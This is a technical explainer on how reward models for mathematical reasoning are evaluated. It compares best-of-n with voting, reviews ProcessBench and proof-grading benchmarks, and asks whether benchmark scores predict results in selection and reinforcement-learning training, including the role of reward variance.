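Majority of the Bests beats best-of-n in every row, and in 25 of the 30 set-ups that Rakhsha and colleagues tried across five problem sets. Much of the gain comes from voting itself, since the weighted vote is usually within two or three points of Majority of the Bests and ties with it in the first row. Best-of-n scores lower than even the plain vote in five of the six rows, so it was a poor choice in these cases to begin with.

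The method works less well when the policy rarely solves a problem but the reward model is accurate. If only one of 128 solutions is correct and it has the highest score, best-of-n selects it, while a vote among groups of 11 will probably miss it. The method also fails almost every time when the most likely answer is wrong, whereas best-of-n occasionally succeeds by luck. The method can't choose among proofs, because it needs final answers that a program can compare.

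Developers should test reward models with the selection rule they plan to use. In the table, GRM leads ArmoRM by 2.8 to 5.1 points under best-of-n, but by only 1.3 to 1.5 points under Majority of the Bests. For a developer who plans to use Majority of the Bests, the best-of-n scores would exaggerate how much the choice of reward model matters.

### Why a curve can't go beyond the pool size

Extending a rising curve beyond the pool size K is unsafe because the pool contains almost none of the part of Q that determines V(n) at larger n.

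Suppose a reward model has a serious fault that affects only the top 0.1% of its scores. A sample of n solutions contains at least one with a score in that range with probability 1 − 0.999^n. Gui and colleagues prove that the fault can change best-of-n accuracy by at most this probability.

| n | Largest possible effect of the fault |
|---|---|
| 32 | 3 points |
| 256 | 23 points |
| 1,000 | 63 points |
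| 5,000 | 99 points |

Two reward models, one with the fault and one without, could therefore have nearly the same curve up to n = 32 and opposite results at n = 5,000. Gui and colleagues show that for any curve measured up to K, there is another that matches it arbitrarily closely up to K and later returns to the pass rate.

Adding problems doesn't solve this. A benchmark with 500 problems and 32 solutions to each has 16,000 solutions, and a few will fall in the top 0.1% for their problem. But the tester can't tell which ones, because the highest-scored of 32 solutions might be in the top 0.1% or only in the top 5%. Comparing raw scores between problems doesn't help much, since a reward model may score every solution higher on some problems than on others.

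Assuming a shape for the distribution, as the formula for n* does, gives an estimate for any n, but the estimate depends on a part of the distribution nobody has observed. A developer who plans to select from 1,000 solutions therefore needs pools of at least 1,000, and preferably several times that.

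## Correct answers reached by wrong reasoning

Best-of-n accuracy gives a reward model full credit for selecting a solution with a correct final answer, even if the reasoning is wrong.

Attempt E, another hypothetical solution to the cable problem, gives the 20% discount to Netflix and Hulu instead of Hulu and Disney Plus. It prices that pair at 16 dollars, adds 10 for Disney Plus and concludes that Tim saves 34 dollars. The answer is right only because all three services cost the same. If Netflix cost 15 dollars, this misreading would give a saving of 30 dollars instead of the correct 29.

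Suppose reward model X scores E highly because the answer is right, while Y scores it low because of the misreading. If the sample also contains the sound solution B, Y selects B, X might select E, and both get credit. If E is the only attempt with the right answer, X selects it and gets credit, while Y has no sound solution to choose and may pick a wrong answer. On these samples, Y's stricter judgement doesn't improve its best-of-n accuracy and can lower it. The second case becomes rarer as n grows, provided the policy sometimes solves the problem soundly.

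### How often it happens

While building *ProcessBench*, the Qwen team at Alibaba counted solutions that reached correct answers by faulty reasoning. They collected 3,400 solutions by 12 open models, half with correct final answers and half with wrong ones. Annotators with doctoral-level expertise looked for the earliest faulty step in each. The team dropped about 30% of the solutions because fewer than three annotators agreed.

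| Problem set | Solutions with a correct answer | Of these, with a faulty step | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 200 | 7 | 3.5% |
| MATH | 500 | 94 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 500 | 161 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | 500 | 259 | 51.8% |

The share rose steeply with difficulty for every model that wrote solutions. The annotators counted missing conditions and missing justifications as faults, along with wrong reasoning, so some of the 259 olympiad solutions may be incomplete rather than mistaken. The solutions date from 2024.

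Newer models still seem to reach correct answers by wrong reasoning. In *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (2026), five models decided correctly about pairs of computer programs on 906 of 1,000 tasks. When they had to write a proof that a verifier would accept, they succeeded on 564. GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded on 188 of its 200 proofs and Opus 5.5 on 109. Some rejected proofs may contain sound ideas in the wrong form, so the difference between 906 and 564 is not a direct count of lucky answers.

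### The ProcessBench task and its F1 score

ProcessBench tests whether a model can find the earliest faulty step in a solution, if there is one. A process reward model only scores steps, so the tester counts the first step that scores below a chosen threshold as its answer.

The result is an F1 score. Let a be the share of faulty solutions in which the model finds the right step, and b the share of sound solutions that it passes. Then

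F1 = 2ab / (a + b).

F1 here is the harmonic mean of two percentages, the share of sound solutions a reward model passes and the share of faulty solutions in which it locates the error. It stays close to the lower of the two. One reward model passed 95.0% of the sound Omni-MATH solutions but located the error in only 4.0% of the faulty ones, so its F1 is 7.7, while a plain average would be 49.5. *Hard2Verify* calls this score "balanced F1" because the usual F1 combines precision and recall instead.

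F1 depends on the threshold, so a reward model that scores everything too high or too low can get a poor F1 even if it ranks solutions well, which is all that best-of-n needs. The threshold also varies between papers. *ProcessBench* uses the value that works best on its GSM8K part, while *DuaShepherd* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) fixes it at 0.5.

### Two tests, two rankings

In January 2025 the Qwen team published a direct comparison of the two kinds of test, *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. They trained process reward models on step labels from different sources:

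- Human labels came from PRM800K.
- For judge labels, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct read each solution and marked the steps.
- For estimated labels, a policy continued the solution eight times from each step, and the step counted as correct if any continuation reached the reference answer.

The team then measured best-of-8 accuracy on seven problem sets, with solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, and F1 on ProcessBench.

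| Step labels | Training solutions | Best-of-8 (%) | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated, the team's own data | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Judge, the same data | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| Human, PRM800K | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |
| Estimated, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |

The two tests rank the first three rows in opposite orders. Attempt E shows how this can happen. If a policy continues from the step that misapplies the discount, it still reaches the answer of 34 dollars, so the estimated label for that step is "correct". A reward model trained on such labels learns to accept the same solutions that best-of-n counts as correct.

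The reversal is weaker evidence than it looks, however, because the best-of-8 scores are so close. The model with estimated labels leads the one with human labels by 1.0 point, and about two thirds of that comes from Minerva Math, where it got about 13 more of the 272 problems right. All four models scored below the 66.2% achieved by majority vote. The Math-Shepherd model came last on both tests, so estimated labels don't guarantee a good best-of-n score. The 16-point gap on ProcessBench is much harder to attribute to chance, so the safest conclusion is that best-of-8 scores barely reflected a large difference in the ability to find errors.

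Wu, Song and colleagues got a similar result with their own models. On ProcessBench, a model trained on PRM800K scored 57.5 and one trained on Math-Shepherd scored 25.3. In best-of-64 on MATH500, the two tied at 47.2% on solutions by a Mistral policy. The PRM800K model led 59.4% to 54.4% on solutions by DeepSeekMath and trailed 80.8% to 82.0% on solutions by Qwen2.5-Math. Combining the two models by multiplying their scores gave a ProcessBench result of 63.0 and matched or beat the better model in all three best-of-64 tests, so each had learned something the other had not.

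The Qwen study has an even starker example. The outcome reward model Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B and the process reward model Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 68.9% and 69.3% in best-of-8, but their F1 scores on ProcessBench were 38.9 and 78.3. The outcome model's low F1 is expected, since it wasn't trained to judge partial solutions, but a developer couldn't have seen this weakness from the best-of-8 scores alone.

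Low F1 scores can also have opposite causes. On OlympiadBench, the Math-Shepherd model passed 93.8% of sound solutions but located only 7.4% of the errors, so it accepted nearly everything. The model trained on the team's own estimated labels passed only 41.3% of sound solutions and located 12.7% of the errors. One possible reason for rejecting so many sound solutions is that estimated labels measure the chance of eventually getting the right answer, which can be low on a hard problem even after a sound step.

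### How many faulty solutions slip through

To see whether reward models catch solutions like attempt E, the Qwen team tested them on the 521 solutions in ProcessBench that have a correct answer but a faulty step. Apart from the two models the team was releasing, every open process reward model located the error less than half the time. The reported figures give the four problem sets equal weight, although GSM8K supplies only seven of the solutions. The last column weights every solution equally.

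| Process reward model | Average of the four sets (%) | Share of all 521 solutions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 58.1 | 65.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 53.9 | 55.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on PRM800K | 38.2 | 33.4 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 27.8 | 16.5 |
| EurusPRM-Stage2 | 27.4 | 21.5 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 13.9 | 14.0 |

Skywork's average owes a lot to four GSM8K solutions. On the other 514 it located 16% of the errors.

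The team trained its two released Qwen2.5-Math-PRM models only on solutions where the estimated labels and a judge agreed on the location of the first error. In a September 2026 comparison by Gan and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM still had the best overall ProcessBench result, although their own reward model was very slightly ahead of it in best-of-n.

### Product, minimum or last step

Best-of-n needs a single score per solution, which the tester can get from the step scores by taking their product, their minimum or only the last one. The rules can disagree, as in this example:

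| Solution | Step scores | Product | Minimum | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Q | 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 | 0.34 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Using the product or minimum of the step scores selects Q, while using the last score selects P. The right choice depends on what the scores mean. If each score is the probability that one step is correct, as with human labels, high later scores don't reduce the doubt about the early step in P that scored 0.5, so the product makes sense. If each score is the probability of eventually reaching the right answer, as with estimated labels, the 0.9 at the end of P already reflects that early doubt, and multiplying the scores would count it several times.

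The Qwen team tested all three rules. These are average best-of-8 accuracies over the same seven sets and with the same 7-billion-parameter policy as before:

| Process reward model | Source of step labels | Last (%) | Product (%) | Minimum (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on Math-Shepherd | Estimated | 65.4 | 64.3 | 64.9 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | Estimated | 63.1 | 64.9 | 63.5 |
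| Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on PRM800K | Human | 64.7 | 64.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Estimate and judge agree | 66.1 | 67.6 | 67.1 |
| EurusPRM-Stage1 | Derived from whole solutions | 58.8 | 61.6 | 62.5 |

The Math-Shepherd model beats the PRM800K model by 0.7 points under the last-step rule but loses by 0.7 points under the minimum rule. The reward models and solutions are the same in both comparisons, so the choice of rule alone reverses the ranking. For EurusPRM-Stage1, switching rules changes the score by 3.7 points, which is more than the gap between most of the models in the table.

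The team concluded that the last step suits estimated labels and that the product or minimum suits human and judge labels. Their results support the first conclusion less well than the second. RLHFlow's model also learned from estimated labels but does best with the product, and when a 72-billion-parameter policy wrote the solutions, the Math-Shepherd model's scores under the three rules were within 0.2 points of one another. A tester should therefore choose the rule for each reward model on a separate set of problems and report it with the score. Using the developer's recommended rule is also reasonable. Picking the best of the three on the test problems would favour models whose scores happen to vary most between rules.

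### Low scores on the final step

Both the product and the minimum depend heavily on the lowest step score, so the team also checked which step received it. For four models (both EurusPRM stages, Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B and Skywork-PRM-7B), it was the final step in more than 40% of solutions. If the lowest score fell at random, it would land on the final step of an eight-step solution 12.5% of the time. The final step usually states the answer, so these models seem to have based their scores more on the answer than on the reasoning before it. The proportion was much lower for the team's own models.

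The Qwen team attributes this behaviour to developers tuning process reward models for best-of-n, which rewards it. Tuning may contribute, but the training labels offer a simpler explanation for at least three of the four models. EurusPRM derives its step scores from labels on whole solutions. Math-Shepherd's labels estimate whether a solution can still reach the right answer, which it can't once it has stated a wrong one. Training on such labels teaches a model to give a wrong final answer a low score, whether or not anyone later tunes it for best-of-n.

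### Scoring solutions without the question

A reward model that checks reasoning should need the question. Xu, Dong and colleagues tested this in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) by deleting the question or replacing it with one from another problem. The table shows average accuracy on MATH500, GSM8K, OlympiadBench and Minerva Math, with n = 8 for the Llama policy and n = 16 for the Qwen policy.

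| Policy and reward model | Policy alone (%) | Best-of-n with the question (%) | Question deleted (%) | Wrong question (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.1 8B outcome model | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.1 8B process model | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, Skywork-o1 1.5B | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, Skywork-o1 7B | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.7 |

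When given solutions without the question, the reward models kept between 71% and 93% of their gain over the policy alone. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly assess whether a solution is coherent rather than whether it solves the problem.

Even without the question, a reward model can still redo the arithmetic, because solutions usually repeat the numbers and often restate the task. It cannot detect a misreading such as the one in attempt A. The small loss therefore suggests that most of the gain comes from detecting errors visible inside the solution or from cues of style, but the experiment can't separate these two. The loss may be larger in other set-ups, as Gui and colleagues found in October 2026 with one reward model that scored solutions alone.

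With the wrong question, accuracy fell back to roughly the level of the policy alone. None of the solutions answers the wrong question, so even a perfect reward model would reject them all, pick more or less at random, and show the same fall. If anything, the fall is evidence that reward models do compare the solution with the question when they have one. Changing the numbers in the question also altered the scores more than deleting it did, especially on GSM8K.

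A more informative test would keep the original question and add a flawless solution to a slightly different problem, such as one where the bundle really costs 8 dollars. A reward model that relies on coherence would score that solution as highly as a sound solution to the original question.

### When the final answer is enough

Best-of-n accuracy still measures what matters to a user who only needs to know how much Tim saves. For that user, attempt E is a success, and a reward model that rejects it is less useful. Best-of-n accuracy also penalises, to some extent, a reward model that accepts misreadings because they look plausible. Such a model will accept them on other problems too, where they lead to wrong answers, and those errors will lower its score on a large benchmark.

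The reply holds only if nobody uses the reasoning. A proof has no final answer, so it has to be judged by its reasoning. A student who learns from attempt E will apply the discount to the wrong pair next time, and with different prices that may give a wrong answer. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) add in *Not All Proofs Are Equal* that explanations for teaching have to be clear and suited to the learner, which even a fully correct solution may not be.

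A policy trained on the selected solutions learns the faulty step along with the right answer, and this is the case developers are most likely to overlook. Rewarding the steps does not always fix this. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), a 0.5-billion-parameter policy often contradicted itself when trained with process rewards alone. Mixing outcome and process rewards produced fewer severe errors, but with such a small policy this is only suggestive.

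### Newer benchmarks for steps and proofs

*Hard2Verify* (October 2025) applies the ProcessBench task to harder problems. Experts judged each of the 1,860 steps in 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to recent olympiad problems, most of which have no short final answer. On finding the first error, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 37.3, down from 78.3 on ProcessBench, and Llama-3.3-70B fell from 58.0 to 2.5. The weaker models failed because they approved almost every step. GPT-5 did best, scoring 69.7 on finding the first error and 89.5 on judging the whole solution.

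The wording of the task affects these scores. When the testers had Gemini 2.5 Pro label every step and worked out the first error from those labels, its score rose from 52.5 to 62.8. The same change lowered Seed-OSS-36B's score from 45.2 to 33.6.

Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, question whether the first error is the right target. A long proof may contain a harmless slip in notation well before the mistake that invalidates it. Their VerifierBench has 888 model-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level, in which experts separated fatal errors from recoverable ones. A model has to judge whether each proof is valid and explain why. The last column gives credit only if both the verdict and the explanation agree with the experts'.

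| Model (July 2026) | Valid proofs accepted (%) | Invalid proofs rejected (%) | Balanced F1, verdict only | Balanced F1, verdict and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 78.9 | 73.3 | 76.0 | 64.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1 | 70.6 | 74.1 | 65.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0 | 49.0 | 64.4 | 55.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4 | 37.9 | 54.4 | 51.0 |

The fall in the last column reflects the same problem in judges, which can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found this too when models judged proofs written in a simple formal style. The best model judged about 98% of them correctly, but three leading models scored 15 to 25 points lower when they also had to explain why a proof was correct.

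With these acceptance rates, the earlier formula for a reward model that only accepts or rejects gives a limit on best-of-n accuracy. If a fifth of a policy's proofs are valid, accuracy would level off at about 42% with GPT-5.5's verdicts and about 28% with Claude Opus 4.8's. Both figures are probably too low for ordinary proofs, because Kong and colleagues deliberately kept proofs on which repeated checks by another model had disagreed.

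Grading on a scale is harder still. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and had models mark them from 0 to 7. They measured agreement with a statistic that is 1 for identical marks and about 0 for chance, and counts large disagreements more heavily. Two human experts reached 0.76. The models in the main comparison stayed below 0.70 even when given a reference solution and a marking scheme. Without these aids, which a reward model doesn't normally have, the best model reached only 0.53. The test used only 48 solutions, so it can't rank models with similar scores.

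Other reported figures for automatic graders are much better. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.93 between an automatic grader's marks and human ones, but warns that the grader can be less accurate on proofs written by AI. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) explains part of the difference. Its automatic grader has a reference solution and guidelines, and the paper compares total marks over 30 problems, where errors on single proofs partly cancel out. That is good enough for ranking policies, but best-of-n chooses among proofs of one problem, so the grader's errors don't average out in this way.

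*TCS-BENCH* (2026) found that models judge their own proofs poorly but other models' proofs fairly well. When one model criticised another's proofs eight times each, a correct proof got more favourable verdicts than an incorrect one in 85% to 90% of comparisons. When Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted its own proof, the verdicts were unanimous 93.4% of the time, so asking it again would add little. A developer who selects among proofs should therefore try a judge from a different model family than the policy.

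For problems that do have a final answer, a tester can keep best-of-n and make the labels stricter. Petrov and colleagues count a solution as correct only if its answer matches the reference and a second check by GPT-OSS-120B finds no gaps in the argument. To test this filter, they compared it with GPT-5.4's judgements on 200 solutions and settled the disagreements by hand. The filter was right 93.5% of the time. Under these labels, a reward model would no longer get credit for selecting attempt E if the second check caught the misreading.

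## Whether the benchmark score predicts results in selection and training

A developer who chooses a reward model by its benchmark score assumes that a higher score means better results in use. To test this, researchers score several reward models on the benchmark, use each one to select solutions or train a policy, and correlate the benchmark scores with the results. Some new benchmarks come with such a test. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which does not cover mathematics, compares its scores with results from both best-of-n selection and training.

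Some papers report the correlation r, which runs from −1 to 1, and others report r², the share of the variation in later results that a straight-line fit on the benchmark scores accounts for. An r of 0.55 corresponds to an r² of only 0.30, so the same relationship can look stronger when reported as r.

### Sixteen benchmark designs

The most detailed test for mathematics comes from the team that built RewardMATH. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) used nine outcome reward models and five process reward models to select among solutions to the problems in MATH500. Two policies, MetaMATH-Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B-Instruct, each wrote 1,024 solutions to every problem.

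They summarised each reward model's choices in one number, γ, which they call the degree of overoptimisation. To calculate it, they plot the gain over a single attempt against x, a measure of how strongly best-of-n changes what the user receives. Here x is the square root of ln n − (n − 1)/n, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the selected solutions and the policy's ordinary ones. It is 0 for a single attempt, 1.8 for n = 64 and 2.4 for n = 1,024. They then fit a curve of the form x(α − βx) to the results. If f is the curve when the true reward does the choosing and g is the curve when the tested reward model does, then

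γ = ∫ |f(x) − g(x)| dx / ∫ f(x) dx,

with x running from 0 to the end of the measured range.

For the true reward, the team used either whether the final answer was correct or the scores of the best selector among the 14, Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-Qwen-2.5-7B. All the figures below use the correctness of the final answer, so f describes a perfect selector. A reward model with a γ of 0 chooses perfectly, and one with a γ of 1 does no better than a single attempt. On the Mistral policy's solutions, γ ranged from 0.42 for Skywork-o1 to 0.99 for Oasst-rm-2.1-pythia-1.4b.

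This makes γ roughly 1 minus the headroom share, measured from the pass rate and averaged over many values of n. Its name is slightly misleading, because a reward model can have a high γ if accuracy rises only a little, even if it never falls.

Measuring γ for one reward model takes more than 500,000 scores, so the team looked for a benchmark that could predict γ with fewer scores. They built 16 benchmarks from MATH500 problems. In the table, "all" means that every correct solution must outscore every incorrect one, and "average" means the share of pairs ranked correctly. "Mixed" solutions come from randomly chosen models.

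| Correct solutions | Incorrect solutions | Rule | r² with γ, Mistral | r² with γ, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 human | 1 GPT-4 | pair | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 1 human | 1 Gemma 2 27B | pair | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 1 human | 1 Qwen1.5 7B | pair | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| 1 human | 1 mixed | pair | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| 1 GPT-4o rewrite | 1 GPT-4 | pair | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| 1 GPT-4o rewrite | 1 Gemma 2 27B | pair | 0.50 | 0.40 |
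| 1 GPT-4o rewrite | 1 Qwen1.5 7B | pair | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| 1 GPT-4o rewrite | 1 mixed | pair | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| 1 GPT-4o rewrite | 1 GPT-4o error in 3 styles | all | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| 1 GPT-4o rewrite | 3 mixed | all | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| 1 GPT-4o solution in 3 styles | 1 GPT-4o error in 3 styles | average | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| 1 GPT-4o solution in 3 styles | 3 mixed | average | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| 1 GPT-4o rewrite | 9 mixed | all | 0.94 | 0.80 |
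| 1 GPT-4o rewrite | 9 mixed | average | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| 3 mixed | 3 mixed | all | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| 3 mixed | 3 mixed | average | 0.89 | 0.71 |

The first row is the RewardBench format. Its scores barely predict how well a reward model selects solutions, even on problems from the same set. Rewriting the human solution improves the prediction only a little if the incorrect solution still comes from GPT-4. Changing both solutions raises r² to 0.82 without adding any comparisons.

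Extra comparisons help if the solutions differ in more than style. Three errors from different models gave an r² of 0.92, compared with 0.21 for one error written in three styles. When errors from a single model were compared against the GPT-4o rewrite, r² ranged from 0.18 to 0.75 depending on the model. With mixed errors, a second random draw changed r² by only 0.001.

Fourteen reward models are enough to separate the worst benchmark designs from the best, but not to rank the good ones. The 95% interval for the r² of 0.82 runs from about 0.5 to 0.94, and the r² of 0.03 could be as high as 0.4. These intervals are probably too narrow because they treat the reward models as independent, although two are from the InternLM family and two from the GRM family.

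### The best designs for selection and for training

Across the 14 reward models, γ and best-of-64 accuracy on MATH500 have an r² of 0.99 for the Mistral policy, calculated from the paper's results for each model. A benchmark that predicts γ therefore predicts results in selection, but this correlation doesn't show whether it predicts results in training.

Kim and colleagues also trained both policies with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method, using ten of the reward models for the Mistral policy and nine for the Llama one. They warn that the designs closest to γ did not best predict the accuracy of the trained policies. The last two rows of the table illustrate this. They use the same solutions and differ only in the scoring rule. These are again calculations from the results for each model:

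| Rule for 3 correct against 3 incorrect | r² with γ, Mistral | r² with trained accuracy, Mistral | r² with trained accuracy, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct above all incorrect | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Average over pairs | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.82 |

The strict rule depends on the lowest-scored correct solution and the highest-scored incorrect one, and best-of-n likewise fails if a single incorrect solution gets the top score. The average uses every pair, which is closer to what training does. The team gives a similar explanation, that PPO needs a stable signal more than a strict ranking. But differences of 0.09 and 0.04 between correlations from ten and nine reward models could easily be due to chance.

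The training results are also hard to predict because they varied so little. The ten Mistral policies, each trained with a different reward model, scored between 26.0% and 30.2% on MATH500, a range of 21 problems. In best-of-64 selection, the same reward models ranged from 26.2% to 56.2%. Skywork-o1 scored 56.2% in selection and Eurus-RM-7B scored 35.6%, but the policies trained with them scored 29.4% and 29.2%. The standard error of each training result is about two points, so much of the policies' ranking may be noise.

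### Correlations from other benchmarks

Other tests of benchmarks cover mathematics as one subject among several, and they measure different things.

Malik and colleagues scored 113 reward models on RewardBench 2 and used each to choose among 16 responses by Tulu 3 8B SFT, a small policy. Average benchmark scores correlated with average accuracy on seven tests at 0.87. Scores on the benchmark's mathematics section predicted accuracy on two of those tests, GSM8K and MATH, especially well. The team then trained the same policy by PPO with 17 reward models and measured the results on nine tests.

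To test RM-Bench, Liu, Yao and colleagues used four reward models from the Tülu family and the policies trained with them using PPO. RM-Bench scores had a correlation of 0.55 with the policies' results in mathematics, code and safety, compared with 0.21 for RewardBench scores. The p-value for the RM-Bench correlation was 0.07, which is consistent with twelve data points, presumably four reward models on three kinds of task. Results that share a reward model are not independent, so the evidence is weaker than even that p-value indicates.

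Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models on data with different shares of the labels reversed. They treated each model in turn as the true reward and compared a policy optimised for it with policies optimised for each of the other nine. This gives 90 combinations without human judgements, but the true reward is another model's score rather than a checked answer.

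| Benchmark score | Later use | Reward models | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2, average | Best-of-16, seven tests | 113 | 0.87 |
| RM-Bench | PPO; mathematics, code, safety | 4 | 0.55 |
| RewardBench | PPO; mathematics, code, safety | 4 | 0.21 |
| Accuracy on mathematics pairs (Wen and colleagues) | Best-of-n, mathematics | 10 | 0.61 |
| Accuracy on mathematics pairs (Wen and colleagues) | PPO, mathematics | 10 | 0.15 |

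The last two figures are rank correlations. In the PPO experiments, accuracy on safety pairs predicted the results on mathematics prompts better than accuracy on mathematics pairs did, at 0.31. Wen and colleagues suggest that different kinds of prompt affect one another during training.

The PPE benchmark has the most realistic test, although not for mathematics. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, trained a language model with each of several reward models and put the resulting models on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two anonymous answers. Among the top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce models that people liked less. People vote for tone and clarity as well as correctness, so a reward model could do badly on this test and still be good at mathematics.

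### What drives the high correlations

A few very poor reward models can produce a high correlation. Twelve of the 17 reward models in the PPO experiment by Malik and colleagues shared the policy's model family and had seen similar prompts in training. For these twelve, the correlation between RewardBench 2 and the training results is 0.88. But the team had deliberately trained three of the twelve on reversed preferences. Without those three, the correlation is −0.26 for RewardBench 2 and −0.44 for the correctness section of PPE. The remaining nine scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2, and the policies trained with them each averaged between 59.5 and 60.7, up from 54.1 before training.

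The benchmark therefore identified reward models bad enough to spoil training, but it could not rank the acceptable ones, which is what a developer usually needs. The results of Kim and colleagues depend less on weak models, though only slightly less for the Llama policy. Leaving out the two reward models with the worst training results lowers the r² of the pair average from 0.83 to 0.69 for the Mistral policy and from 0.82 to 0.42 for the Llama policy.

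The other five reward models in the experiment by Malik and colleagues came from a different base model or were trained on different prompts. One of them, built on Llama 8B Instruct, was the best of all 17 at selection and had the highest benchmark score. Training with it raised the policy's average only from 54.1 to 54.5. The team recommends applying a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to the policy's own base model, instead of using the finished reward model.

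Model size can also create a correlation between ranking accuracy and the quality of a policy's answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods in which the policy acts as its own reward model. With one method, the two were weakly correlated because larger models were better at both, and the correlation disappeared among models of the same size.

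Nearly all these policies date from 2024 and have 8 billion parameters or fewer. Malik and colleagues tried stronger policies for their selection experiment but rejected them because too many of the 16 responses were correct. Their correlation of 0.87 therefore comes from a policy they chose because it made enough mistakes, and the correlation may not hold for 2026 policies on harder problems.

Kim and colleagues built their benchmarks from MATH500 and measured selection on the same set, but this overlap is a less serious problem than it appears. They repeated the selection experiment on 390 problems from the Chinese college-entrance exam. For the strict test of three against three, r² between benchmark score and best-of-64 accuracy is 0.94 on MATH500 and 0.93 on the exam problems. Both sets contain school mathematics, so the result is little evidence about proofs or research questions.

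### Equal selection, unequal training

Best-of-n uses only the top-ranked solution. Training uses the score differences among all the solutions in a group, and it keeps drawing new groups from a changing policy.

Suppose a policy writes eight solutions to a problem, three correct and five wrong. Three hypothetical reward models score them as follows. Training uses the numbers in brackets, which are each score's difference from the group average.

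| Reward model | First correct | Second correct | Third correct | Each of the five wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 (+0.475) | 0.8 (+0.375) | 0.7 (+0.275) | 0.2 (−0.225) |
| Y | 0.9 (+0.525) | 0.3 (−0.075) | 0.3 (−0.075) | 0.3 (−0.075) |
| Z | 0.509 (+0.00475) | 0.508 (+0.00375) | 0.507 (+0.00275) | 0.502 (−0.00225) |

All three select the first correct solution, so they tie in best-of-8. In training, X encourages every correct solution and discourages every wrong one. Y gives the same score to every solution except the one it selects, so it discourages the other two correct solutions as much as the five wrong ones.

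Y is even less useful if training uses groups of four. Half of these groups leave out Y's top-scoring solution, and all their scores are equal, so the policy learns nothing from them. With X, that happens only when all four solutions are wrong, which is 7% of the groups. A selection test with a smaller n would also reveal Y's weakness, since its best-of-4 accuracy on this pool is 64% with ties broken at random, compared with 93% for X.

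Z ranks the solutions in the same order as X, so the two have the same pairwise accuracy and no selection test can distinguish them. But the differences between Z's scores are a hundredth as large, so a policy trained with Z would learn far more slowly under the same training settings.

### Reward variance

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) analyse the problem with Z mathematically in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* They define reward variance as the average squared distance between a solution's score and the mean score, over the solutions a given policy writes to a given problem. In the example, the reward variance is 0.087 for X, 0.039 for Y and about 0.000009 for Z.

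They prove that the time a policy needs to improve by a fixed amount is at least proportional to v^(−1/3), where v is the reward variance averaged over the training problems. Z's variance is 1/10,000 of X's, so its minimum time is about 22 times as long. So training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, but in best-of-n such a model is always the best choice.

Multiplying Z's scores by 100 would fix it, and Razin and colleagues put all their reward models on a common scale before comparing them. Multiplying by a constant does not help when a reward model spreads its scores widely overall but gives nearly equal scores to the solutions that this particular policy tends to write. Some training methods, such as GRPO, divide the score differences in each group of solutions by the standard deviation of the group's scores. This enlarges small differences even when they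 are only noise, for example among eight equally good solutions.

The same reward model can therefore have high variance for one policy and low variance for another. The variance can also shrink during training, since a reward model that easily separates a weak policy's solutions may give almost the same score to everything the policy writes once it has improved.

In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy on general instructions and used ArmoRM's scores as the ground truth. One reward model had perfect accuracy because it kept ArmoRM's ranking, but it shrank the differences between scores, giving a variance of 0.111. The other reward models had variances from 0.314 to 0.630 and correctly ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's own responses. The policy trained with the perfectly accurate model improved significantly more slowly than those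 trained with the others.

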